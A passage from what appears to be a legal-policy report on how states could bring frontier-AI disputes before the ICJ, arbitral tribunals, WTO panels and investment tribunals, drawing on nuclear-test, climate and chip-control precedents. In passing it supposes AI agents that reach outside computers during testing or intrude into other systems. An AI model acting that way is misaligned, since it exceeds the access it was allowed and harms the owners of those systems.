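A full case takes years, but the Court can order provisional measures within weeks. Ukraine filed its case against Russia on 26 February 2022, and on 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. The Court issued an order within about a day in the case of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the Court held for the first time that such orders are binding. States still do not always comply. Four years after the order to Russia, AP's *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) noted that the attacks were continuing in violation of it.

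To get an order, the claimant must show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are at least plausible, and that there is a real and imminent risk of harm that a later judgment could not repair. Sudan failed on jurisdiction in 2025 when it accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide, because the Emirates had opted out of the ICJ clause in the Genocide Convention. The Court removed the case from its list two months after Sudan filed it.

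A state trying to stop a training run would have difficulty showing that harm was imminent. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on their shared river. The judges refused by fourteen votes to one because construction posed no imminent threat of irreparable damage and the mills would not start operating for at least a year. They added that Uruguay was building at its own risk, since it might later lose the case. A developer's home state would compare training to building the mills and deployment to running them. The claimant would need evidence that the particular model could do serious damage before release, for instance because its agents can reach outside computers during tests.

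Chip controls raise a different problem because money can usually make up for lost sales and delayed products. In 2018 Iran used a 1955 treaty to win an order against renewed American sanctions, but the order covered only medicines, food, and parts and services for the safety of civil aircraft. A state cut off from AI chips would have to tie its request to a comparable need, such as keeping hospital systems running. The United States announced on the day of the order that it would end the treaty.

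### When the state that matters is absent

A claimant that cannot sue the United States or China might instead sue an ally or supplier that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The *Monetary Gold* rule limits this tactic, because the Court will not decide a claim that requires it to rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party to the case. In 1943 German forces took gold belonging to Albania's national bank from Rome, and after the war Italy claimed it as compensation for a wrong that Albania had allegedly done to it. The Court declined to decide the claim in 1954 because Albania was not a party. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal sued Australia for making a seabed treaty with Indonesia. The Court applied the same rule because the claim depended on whether Indonesia was lawfully in the territory.

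The rule does not always bar a case against just one of the states allegedly responsible for a wrong. In 1992 the Court let Nauru's case against Australia over phosphate mining proceed, although Britain and New Zealand had administered the island jointly with Australia. A judgment against Australia might have had implications for the other two, but the Court did not have to judge their conduct first.

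In an AI dispute, the distinction depends on how the claimant frames its complaint. Suppose a small state sues the Netherlands, home to the maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, for helping the United States to permit an unlawful training run. The Court would decline to hear the case because it would first have to find that the United States had broken the law. If the same state sued the United Kingdom for failing to assess the risks of a data centre on British soil, the case could go ahead even if an American company ran the centre, because the claim would concern Britain's own duty.

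It is harder to find a forum for a claim that several AI powers must negotiate a halt together. When the Marshall Islands sued the UK over disarmament talks, the UK objected that the Court could not judge one participant in such talks without the others. The Court dismissed the case on another ground and left the objection undecided.

### Nuclear programmes before the Court

The closest precedents for a lawsuit against a dangerous technology programme concern nuclear weapons. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over radioactive fallout from its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries' territory while the cases were pending. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, refused to appear, and continued testing that summer and the next.

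In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France because France had intended to be bound by them, even though no other state had formally accepted them. The Court considered the applicants' real aim to be ending the tests, so it found nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was lawful. Four dissenting judges objected that Australia had asked for exactly that ruling.

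The *Nuclear Tests* judgments suggest that an AI case could achieve something modest but useful by pressing a government to make a public promise, which may then be enforceable. A president who announced that companies in his country would train no model above a stated size could bind the state, if he intended to. A company executive who said the same would bind at most the company. The wording of the promise also matters. When France announced underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. Similarly, a promise about the size of training runs would leave a government free to allow dangerous work by other methods.

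In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states. Six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction and did not respond to the invitation to do so, so only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went ahead. The Court dismissed the British case because it found that no dispute existed, and dismissed the Indian and Pakistani cases on the same ground by nine votes to seven. Britain responded in 2017 by excluding nuclear disarmament from its declaration unless the other four nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent, and by introducing the notice requirement.

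A state bringing a claim over AI would start from a weaker position than the Marshall Islands did, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, while no treaty obliges states to negotiate limits on frontier AI. It could easily avoid the defect that defeated the 2014 cases by sending a diplomatic note first. A more lasting problem is that the respondent may react as Britain did and change the terms of its consent to the Court's jurisdiction, so the claimant may get only one attempt at a test case.

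### A judgment the loser refused to accept

*Nicaragua v. United States*, which also set the effective control test, shows how a great power can try to avoid the Court at each stage of a case. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States announced that its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But it had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending the declaration, and the Court held it to that promise. The Court also found jurisdiction under a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries.

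The United States stopped taking part in Nicaragua's case against it in January 1985 and lost on the merits in June 1986. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment under Article 94 of the UN Charter, and the United States vetoed a draft resolution in July and another in October. The General Assembly called for compliance, without effect. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped its claim for compensation.

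The United States has since withdrawn its consent in other fields after unfavourable rulings. In 2005 it left the protocol under which Mexico had successfully sued over foreigners on death row. A legal adviser should assume the leading AI powers would do the same, because each regards AI as vital to its security.

Such a judgment would be a poor way to stop a training run that finishes in three months, but it still has some value. Lawyers have cited *Nicaragua* for forty years, and a finding of illegality can help other governments justify lawful countermeasures or win votes in the UN General Assembly.

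### Advisory opinions

An advisory opinion avoids the need for states' consent, because the Court answers a UN body and does not decide a case between states. The General Assembly is the most likely body to ask about AI. Article 18 of the Charter requires two thirds of the votes cast for "important questions" and a simple majority for others, and abstentions do not count. In practice a simple majority has been enough to request an opinion. In December 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court accepted the request, although only about 64 per cent of the votes cast were in favour. A coalition that included no major AI power could therefore pass a request for an opinion on frontier AI.

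The Security Council can also request an advisory opinion, with nine of its fifteen votes, but a permanent member would probably claim a veto. The Council has requested only one, in 1970, on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia.

Specialised agencies have a narrower right to request advisory opinions. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its legal obligations, given the health and environmental effects. In 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) sets out the three conditions the Court applied: the agency must have authority to make requests, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO's request failed the last condition because the agency's task is to deal with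 the effects of nuclear weapons on health, and those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the Court contrasted the UN's general powers with the "sectorial" powers of its agencies.

On the same day, the Court voted thirteen to one to comply with the Assembly's request for an opinion on a similar question. The Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost any international matter, and the Assembly had worked on disarmament for decades. The ICJ's *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons* (1996) records that 28 states sent written statements. The Court's answer satisfied few people. By the President's casting vote after a seven to seven split, the Court said that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide about an extreme case in which a state's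 survival was at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, and the Marshall Islands relied on that finding eighteen years later.

The WHO ruling makes it fairly clear which UN bodies could ask the Court about AI. The International Labour Organization could ask what its conventions require of governments when employers use AI to monitor workers. It made a similar request in 2023, asking whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike. The International Telecommunication Union could probably ask about AI agents that disrupt telecommunications networks, and the International Civil Aviation Organization about AI in air traffic control. UNESCO has the broadest claim of any agency because its field includes science and it adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. But if it asked whether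 a state may permit a dangerous training run, it would invite the objection that defeated the WHO's request. The General Assembly is the only safe choice for that general question. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no authority to request an opinion, although the Assembly could try to grant it some.

States sometimes object that a request for an advisory opinion brings a dispute between two states before the Court without the consent of one of them. Britain argued this when the UN General Assembly asked about the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. The Court still answered, and said in 2019 that Britain should end its administration of the islands. Britain rejected the opinion at first but signed a treaty in 2025 to hand them over. Other pressures contributed to that change, so the case shows only that an opinion can strengthen a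 weaker state's bargaining position over several years.

### The climate opinion as a model

Pacific law students and the government of Vanuatu produced the most relevant recent example. On 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm. The request had 132 co-sponsors (Le Moli, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, 2026). The Assembly adopted it by consensus (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026), so no large emitter had to vote against it.

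The ICJ's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) sets out the timetable of the proceedings. The Court first set a deadline of October 2023 for written statements, then moved it to January and later to March 2024 after governments and international organisations asked for more time. Comments on those statements followed in August. In November the judges met scientists who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and in December they held two weeks of hearings. They delivered a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, almost 28 months after the request.

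Participation in the advisory proceedings set records for the Court. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) counts 91 written statements, 62 written comments, and oral statements by 96 states and 11 organisations. The United States and China filed written statements. Neither would have had to defend its conduct, because the Court described the law in general terms and left the responsibility of particular states to later cases.

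The Court said that the standard of due diligence is stringent and that a state owes its climate obligations to the international community as a whole. It also rejected the argument that the climate treaties displace all other law. That rejection would matter for AI because a state could argue that joining a weak AI agreement frees it from older duties to prevent harm.

The follow-up took another ten months. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the opinion as an authoritative contribution to clarifying the law and to call on states to comply with the obligations it identified. China, France and the United Kingdom voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and India abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026). The American delegate objected that the text treated a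 non-binding opinion as if it imposed obligations, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. Supporters had to compromise to get this result, and the Moscow-based ICLRC found that negotiators had diluted many of the draft's original ambitions. Climate Rights International complained in *Flawed Resolution Affirms Landmark ICJ Climate Opinion* (2026) that the follow-up mechanism cannot assess compliance or determine responsibility. The Secretary-General is due to report in 2027, and the subject will be on the Assembly's agenda in 2028, according to IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*.

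No government or UN body is known to have proposed a similar request about AI. The Assembly has asked about subjects such as Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory and the status of Kosovo, and UNU's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* describes some of its past questions. If the Assembly asked about AI in October 2026, the Court would answer in early 2029 at the pace of the climate proceedings. A request for urgency could shorten the wait. In December 2024 the Assembly asked about Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations in the occupied territory, and the Court answered in ten months.

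A well-drafted AI question would copy the general form of the climate one. It could cover what states must do under existing law to prevent significant cross-border harm from frontier AI, whether they must assess the risks before a large training run begins, and to whom they owe these duties. Answers would settle several points that a claimant can now argue only by analogy, including whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace.

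The Court may say less than the sponsors hope. Scientists agree less about AI than about climate change, and judges who are unsure of the facts may offer only general statements, or divide as they did over nuclear weapons. An unhelpful answer would be hard to undo, because a government accused of carelessness could cite it in its defence for decades. The sponsors would do better to ask about harm that AI agents have already caused, and about risk assessment, than about whether developing superintelligence is lawful.

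### Arbitration by agreement

Two states that don't want to use the ICJ can arbitrate instead. They choose the arbitrators, the law, the timetable and how much of the case stays secret. Secrecy matters when the evidence includes a company's model or a ministry's network logs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which has no standing bench of judges despite its name, can administer the case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026) reports that it administered 251 cases in 2025, although only a small share of its work is between states. Both the United States and China are members.

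Arbitration can be quick when the parties want it to be. In 2008 Sudan's government and the southern liberation movement agreed to arbitrate the boundaries of the Abyei region, and the tribunal issued its award about a year later. But when the Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013 under a compulsory clause in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, China refused to take part. It also rejected the 2016 award, which went largely against its claims in the South China Sea.

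Hostile states sometimes agree to arbitrate if the agreement gives each of them something else it wants. In 1981 Iran released its American hostages, the United States released frozen Iranian assets, and the two governments set up the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal as part of the same bargain. Some of the money went into an account that paid awards to American claimants, so enforcement did not depend on Iran's goodwill. Washington and Beijing might make a similar bargain over AI incidents if it came with something like relief from chip controls.

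The *Trail Smelter* case is the best model for a technical dispute. From the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to the start of 1932. The two governments asked a tribunal whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington since then and, if so, what compensation was due. They also asked whether the smelter should refrain from causing damage in future, what measures it should adopt, and what compensation, if any, should follow from the answers to those two questions. Because Canada had agreed to answer for the company, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the smelter's conduct counted as Canada's.

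The tribunal had three members, one from each country and a Belgian chairman, and each government appointed a scientist to assist them. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded $78,000 for further damage but said they didn't yet know enough to set permanent rules. They ordered a trial period in which technical consultants measured the gas, the wind and the effects on plants. In their final award in 1941, the arbitrators used those results to set emission limits that varied with the weather and the growing season, required the smelter to keep monitoring instruments, and provided a way to revise the rules later.

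An agreement over a harmful AI agent could follow this design closely. The developer's home state would accept responsibility for the company named in the agreement, and the parties would ask the tribunal to decide which agent got into which systems, what the damage cost, and what safeguards the company must maintain. Each side would appoint a machine-learning specialist, who could examine the logs but would have to keep them secret. If the cause remained unclear, the tribunal could restrict the agent's access to outside networks for a trial period while the specialists tested it, and then set lasting conditions.

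*Trail Smelter* is a weaker precedent for a dispute over a rival's training run. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, which a state cannot provide when it fears harm from a future model. The parties could write a lower standard into their agreement, such as a credible risk of severe harm, and let the specialists judge whether a run meets it. They would also need a much faster procedure, since the tribunal issued its final award about six years after the convention was signed.

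## Trade and investment tribunals

Every state that joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) agrees in advance that any other member may take it before a panel for breaking WTO rules, and it cannot attach reservations to that consent. The eleven AI powers and suppliers whose consent to ICJ jurisdiction is patchy are all members, and so is Taiwan, under the name Chinese Taipei. The United States and China can therefore bring cases against each other, and have often done so.

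A measure on AI might also break WTO rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as chips, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services such as cloud computing, and the TRIPS agreement covers patents and other intellectual property. A government that loses access to chips, or whose companies lose a foreign market for their chatbots, therefore has good reason to call its grievance a trade dispute, even if both sides know the real issue is security or who will lead in AI.

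### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO case starts with a request for consultations. If 60 days of talks fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, made up of all 166 WTO members, to set up a panel. The respondent can block the first panel request but not the second, which can be rejected only by a unanimous decision that includes the complainant.

Brazil is going through these steps over extra US tariffs, which reach 37.5 per cent on some goods. The two governments held talks on 25 September 2026 without reaching agreement. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that members considered the request for a panel on 24 November. The United States blocked it, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request at the meeting scheduled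 for 17 December, the panel will be set up automatically.

A panel normally has three members, whom the WTO's Director-General appoints if the parties cannot agree. Panels are supposed to report within nine months but usually take longer. The report binds the parties once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which happens automatically unless every member objects or one of the parties appeals. The loser must then bring its measure into line with the rules, normally within 15 months. It owes nothing for the trade it blocked in the meantime, and a panel cannot order it to suspend the measure during the case. Since new generations of AI chips appear every year or two, a government could achieve what it wanted from a restriction on chips even if it eventually loses the case.

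If the loser does not comply, the winner may retaliate by raising tariffs or suspending other obligations, up to the value of the trade it is losing. This works better for large economies than for small ones, which mostly hurt themselves by taxing imports.

### Appeals that nobody hears

Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which needs three judges to hear a case. It has had fewer than three since December 2019 because the United States, which accuses it of overstepping its mandate, blocks new appointments. The United States did so for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). In May, Colombia proposed on behalf of 130 members to start filling the vacancies, and the United States replied that the proposal did not address its concerns (EIN Presswire, *Members consider Chinese request for dispute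 panel*, 2026).

The loser of a panel case can still file an appeal, and the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Nobody can hear the appeal, so the report never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The WTO's director of legal affairs counts 25 such appeals, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

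The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the dispute system has stopped functioning, though she concedes that a losing party can appeal a ruling to an Appellate Body that is unable to hear it, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new disputes, accepted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight other cases, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. These figures show that the procedure still helps governments that want to settle, but they are less encouraging for a dispute in which the respondent thinks its security is at stake and does not want to settle.

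In 2020 a group of members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets members agree to arbitrate. Participants promise not to appeal into the void against each other and to take any appeal to three arbitrators, whom they draw at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 raised the number of participants to 62, with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Together with the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), that gives the following membership:

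| Region | Participants |
|---|---|
| Europe | The EU and its 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Cambodia, China, Hong Kong, Japan, Macao, Malaysia, New Zealand, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, Viet Nam |
| Americas | Barbados, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay |
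| Africa | Benin |

China and the European Union belong to the World Trade Organization's interim appeal arrangement (MPIA), but the United States, India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates do not. China could therefore get a final ruling on Dutch export licences for chip-making machines, but not on American controls on chips.

The arrangement has produced two appeal awards so far, and the second is more relevant to AI. Chinese courts had stopped owners of patents on mobile phone standards from suing in other countries, and the EU complained in February 2022. Arbitrators ruled for the EU in July 2025, almost three and a half years later. China had agreed to the procedure and lost, so a leading AI power will submit to binding rulings on technology, at least when security is not the issue. Pelc, in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, finds that governments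 joined mainly for the chance to bring challenges. A state that expects mostly to be a respondent, like the United States in disputes over AI chips, has less to gain. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

### China's case against the chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines to China. On 12 December China requested consultations at the WTO (case DS615). The US Trade Representative's case record, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the rules that China invokes.

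China's central claim is under Article XI:1 of the GATT, which prohibits bans and quotas on exports as well as imports. A licence requirement that the government uses to refuse sales is fairly clearly such a restriction. Article I:1 requires a member to give every other member's trade the same advantages, which the United States does not do if it lets a chip be exported freely to Japan but not to China. China also argues that the United States administers its rules unfairly and did not publish them properly (Article X), and that the rules conflict with the agreements on investment measures, patents and services.

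The United States did not answer these claims in detail. It agreed to consult, but Pagán, then its ambassador to the WTO, wrote that "issues of national security are not susceptible to review" in WTO dispute settlement (Pagán 2023). The same letter let Taiwan join the talks because its chip industry earned 26 per cent of world semiconductor revenue. A spokesman for the Trade Representative said that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*.

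The case is still listed as pending, and the American record shows no request for a panel. China could have had one within months, so it presumably doesn't want one. Winning would be of little practical use, because the United States would appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases, and losing would give every other government a precedent for similar controls on China. China also has its own export controls to protect. In October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Commerce Ministry argued that others might misuse the technology to attack critical infrastructure, which is close to the American argument for chip controls.

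In January 2026 the United States began reviewing export licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. In November it proposed to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures and called for talks, according to Jornal do Comércio's *China ameaça retaliar se EUA restringirem acesso remoto a chips de IA* (2026).

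A ban on remote access would be harder to challenge than a ban on shipping chips. The GATS mostly protects foreign suppliers entering a market, not foreign customers a government wants to exclude, and unlike the rules for goods, it has no general ban on export limits. Malaysia or Thailand might have a better claim than China. The same proposal would require licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, and these countries could argue that the United States treats them worse than other WTO members.

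### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

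The GATS and the TRIPS agreement have similar articles. For decades governments argued over whether the words "which it considers" leave the whole matter to the state that invokes the exception. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel ruled on this for the first time. In 2016 Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through Russia to Kazakhstan and other countries. It invoked Article XXI and said the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that panels cannot review such a claim.

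The panel disagreed. It held that judges must decide objectively whether one of the three situations exists, and described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or a comparable crisis. The state may then define its own essential security interests in good faith and choose its own measures, as long as it is not implausible that they protect those interests. Russia won on this test because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been an emergency since 2014. The panel added that the further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain its interests.

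Saudi Arabia failed the last part of the test in 2020. The panel accepted the country's break in relations with Qatar as an emergency, but saw no connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in five cases. Four concerned its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the panels held that worldwide overproduction of steel was not an emergency comparable in gravity to war. The fifth concerned a rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The panel recognised serious tension over Hong Kong but found that it was not grave enough either. The United States said that it alone decides what its security requires, and appealed all five rulings to an appeals body that could not hear them. China filed its complaint about chips three days after the steel rulings.

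American chip controls would stand a much better chance than the steel tariffs. The United States could rely on the second situation, supply to a military establishment, which requires no emergency. The word "indirectly" could cover chips that a Chinese company buys for a chatbot and an army might later use for planning or cyber operations. Panels have rarely interpreted this part of the article, so its limits are uncertain. China would reply that a ban on whole categories of commercial hardware cannot be about military supply, and that the United States undermined its own argument by agreeing to sell the H200. Even so, a panel that asks only whether the controls plausibly protect security interests would probably accept them for the most advanced chips.

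The 25 per cent tariff that the United States put on some advanced AI chips in January 2026 looks harder to justify as protection against a hostile army than a ban on selling chips to that army. The tariff applies to imported chips that are not for the US technology supply chain, and the United States promised in the 1990s to charge no duty on semiconductors.

### What a panel could decide about frontier AI

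Trade panels review government measures that affect trade. They could decide whether a chip ban, a tariff on AI hardware or the exclusion of a foreign model breaks trade rules, but not whether a developer should stop a training run, because no trade rule limits domestic training. They also could not award damages for an intrusion by an AI agent. A government could raise safety only as a defence, for example by arguing that its ban on a foreign model was necessary to protect human life or public order. The panel could consult experts before deciding whether the ban was necessary.

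The closest precedent for a ban on a chatbot is *US – Gambling* (2005), in which Antigua complained that American laws kept its online casinos out. Under the GATS, a member has to open only the service sectors it has listed in its schedule. The Appellate Body held that the United States had listed gambling, perhaps without meaning to, and that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but the United States had not shown that they applied equally to domestic companies taking online bets on horse races. A government would have the same problem if it banned a foreign chatbot but let a domestic one with the same flaws stay on the market. Even a successful complaint may bring little relief, since the United States never opened its market and arbitrators in 2007 allowed Antigua to retaliate by only $21 million a year.

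It is unclear how AI models fit into the older categories. A chatbot might count as a computer service, which many members have listed, or as something newer that they have not. Model weights on a disk look like a good, but the same weights sent over a network might be a service. Since 1998 members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. That agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, after members failed to reach consensus at a conference in Cameroon. Mail & Guardian reports that by May, 60 of the 166 members had accepted a permanent ban on these duties among themselves. The lapsed agreement no longer prevents the rest from charging duties on downloads of foreign models, although other WTO rules may.

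No known WTO complaint from 2025 or 2026 deals directly with AI models or AI chips. The nearest is China's case against India over tariffs on information technology goods and incentives for solar energy. China made its first request for a panel in May 2026, according to EIN Presswire. The EU is pursuing a second patent case against China, over Chinese courts that set worldwide royalty rates for technologies such as 5G without the patent owners' consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU challenges Chinese patent court powers in pivotal WTO dispute* (2026).

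Governments also use WTO committees, which are quick and cheap but cannot issue rulings. In June 2026 China objected in the services council to a draft EU cybersecurity law, fearing that vague terms such as "high-risk suppliers" would be used to exclude Chinese companies. Ekovitrin's *Çin, AB'nin yeni ticaret ve teknoloji düzenlemelerini DTÖ'ye şikayet etti* reports that China asked the EU to delete or substantially revise those provisions. A complaint at this stage may do more good than a panel ruling years later, because the EU can still change the text without admitting a breach.

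### Regional agreements and the choice between forums

Many states also belong to regional trade agreements with their own panels, such as the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) and the Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP). These agreements often have more modern rules on digital trade. The USMCA, for example, bars a government from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software, although a regulator may ask for it in a specific investigation. A law that made every foreign developer hand over its code before release could violate this rule. Whether a model's weights count as source code is unsettled.

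A USMCA case also shows how a panel might treat a precautionary ban. In 2023 Mexico prohibited genetically modified maize in tortillas and dough, and the United States complained. In December 2024 the panel found that Mexico had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, and Mexico dropped the ban within two months. The panel relied on special food safety rules that do not apply to AI, but a government planning to exclude a model would still be wise to do a risk assessment first.

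Regional agreements have two large drawbacks for AI disputes. First, their security exceptions are often broader than the WTO's. The USMCA's exception covers whatever a state considers necessary for its essential security interests, without listing situations that a panel could check. Second, no regional agreement with independent panels links the United States and China. Their 2020 trade deal provides only for talks between increasingly senior officials. If those fail, the complaining side may suspend its own obligations, and the other side may not retaliate if it accepts that the suspension was in good faith. China and its Asian neighbours have a regional agreement, RCEP, but its members excluded the electronic commerce chapter from dispute settlement.

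Where both a regional panel and the WTO are open, the complainant can go forum shopping. Marc Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that complainants consider both where they are likely to win and where a ruling will be useful later. A WTO ruling affects relations with every member, including those that might use it against the complainant, whereas a regional ruling affects only a few partners. Some governments would rather have no precedent at all and do not file. Busch's two examples are Mexico's challenge to American duties on brooms before a regional panel and the United States' challenge to Canadian restrictions on magazines at the WTO. Two cases cannot prove a general pattern, but the argument fits DS615 well, since China has reasons to fear a broad precedent on export controls whichever side wins.

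Most modern agreements limit forum shopping with a clause that makes the first choice final. Under the USMCA, a state that has requested a panel in one forum cannot take the same matter to another. The South American bloc Mercosur agreed on a similar clause in February 2002, after Brazil had lost a case about Argentine poultry duties before a Mercosur tribunal in 2001 and then challenged the same duties at the WTO. Brazil largely won the WTO case in 2003.

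*Mexico – Soft Drinks* (2006) shows what can happen when one of the forums does not work. Mexico believed the United States had broken a promise under NAFTA, the predecessor of the USMCA, to let in more Mexican sugar. It asked for a NAFTA panel in 2000, but the case stalled because the United States did not appoint its panellists. In 2002 Mexico put a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which put American corn syrup at a disadvantage. The United States sued Mexico at the WTO in response.

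Mexico asked the WTO panel to decline the case against its soft drink tax, arguing that the tax was part of a wider dispute that belonged before a NAFTA panel. The panel refused, and the Appellate Body agreed that a WTO panel cannot simply decline a case that is properly before it. The Appellate Body left open whether some other legal obstacle could prevent a panel from ruling, and noted that Mexico had not relied on NAFTA's choice-of-forum clause. Mexico lost and later withdrew the tax. A state that retaliates over AI outside the WTO, for instance by taxing American cloud services after the United States blocks a regional panel, could end up in the same position, with the WTO judging its retaliation but not the grievance behind it.

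### When a company sues a state

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring an international claim itself, without waiting for its government. More than 2,000 are in force, most of them between two states. Each state consents to arbitration in the treaty, as a standing offer to investors from the other, and an investor accepts by filing a claim. Arbitrators appointed by the two sides then decide the case, often under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, or UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission.

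The company has to show that it is an investor of one state with an investment in the other. Treaties usually define investment broadly, including shares, factories, contracts and intellectual property. A data centre would normally qualify, but merely selling a chatbot to foreign customers over the internet might not. Shareholders can usually claim in their own name under these treaties, despite the rule in *Barcelona Traction* that only the company's own home state may bring a claim.

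Most treaties contain the same few protections. A state may not expropriate an investment, directly or through regulation with an equivalent effect, except for a public purpose and with compensation. It must also treat investors fairly and equitably, which tribunals interpret as ruling out arbitrary decisions and broken assurances, and it may not discriminate against them. Tribunals nearly always award money and rarely order a government to issue a licence or withdraw a law. A winning investor can have courts in most countries seize the state's commercial property to pay the award.

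### The Nexperia claim

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics, not AI processors. In late September 2025, the Dutch economics minister used an emergency law on the supply of goods to give himself power over major company decisions because he feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. Separately, non-Chinese executives of Nexperia went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which in October imposed emergency measures that took control away from the Chinese management. China responded with export restrictions that disrupted Nexperia's production in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* reports that the minister suspended his order on 19 November after assurances that China would lift the restrictions.

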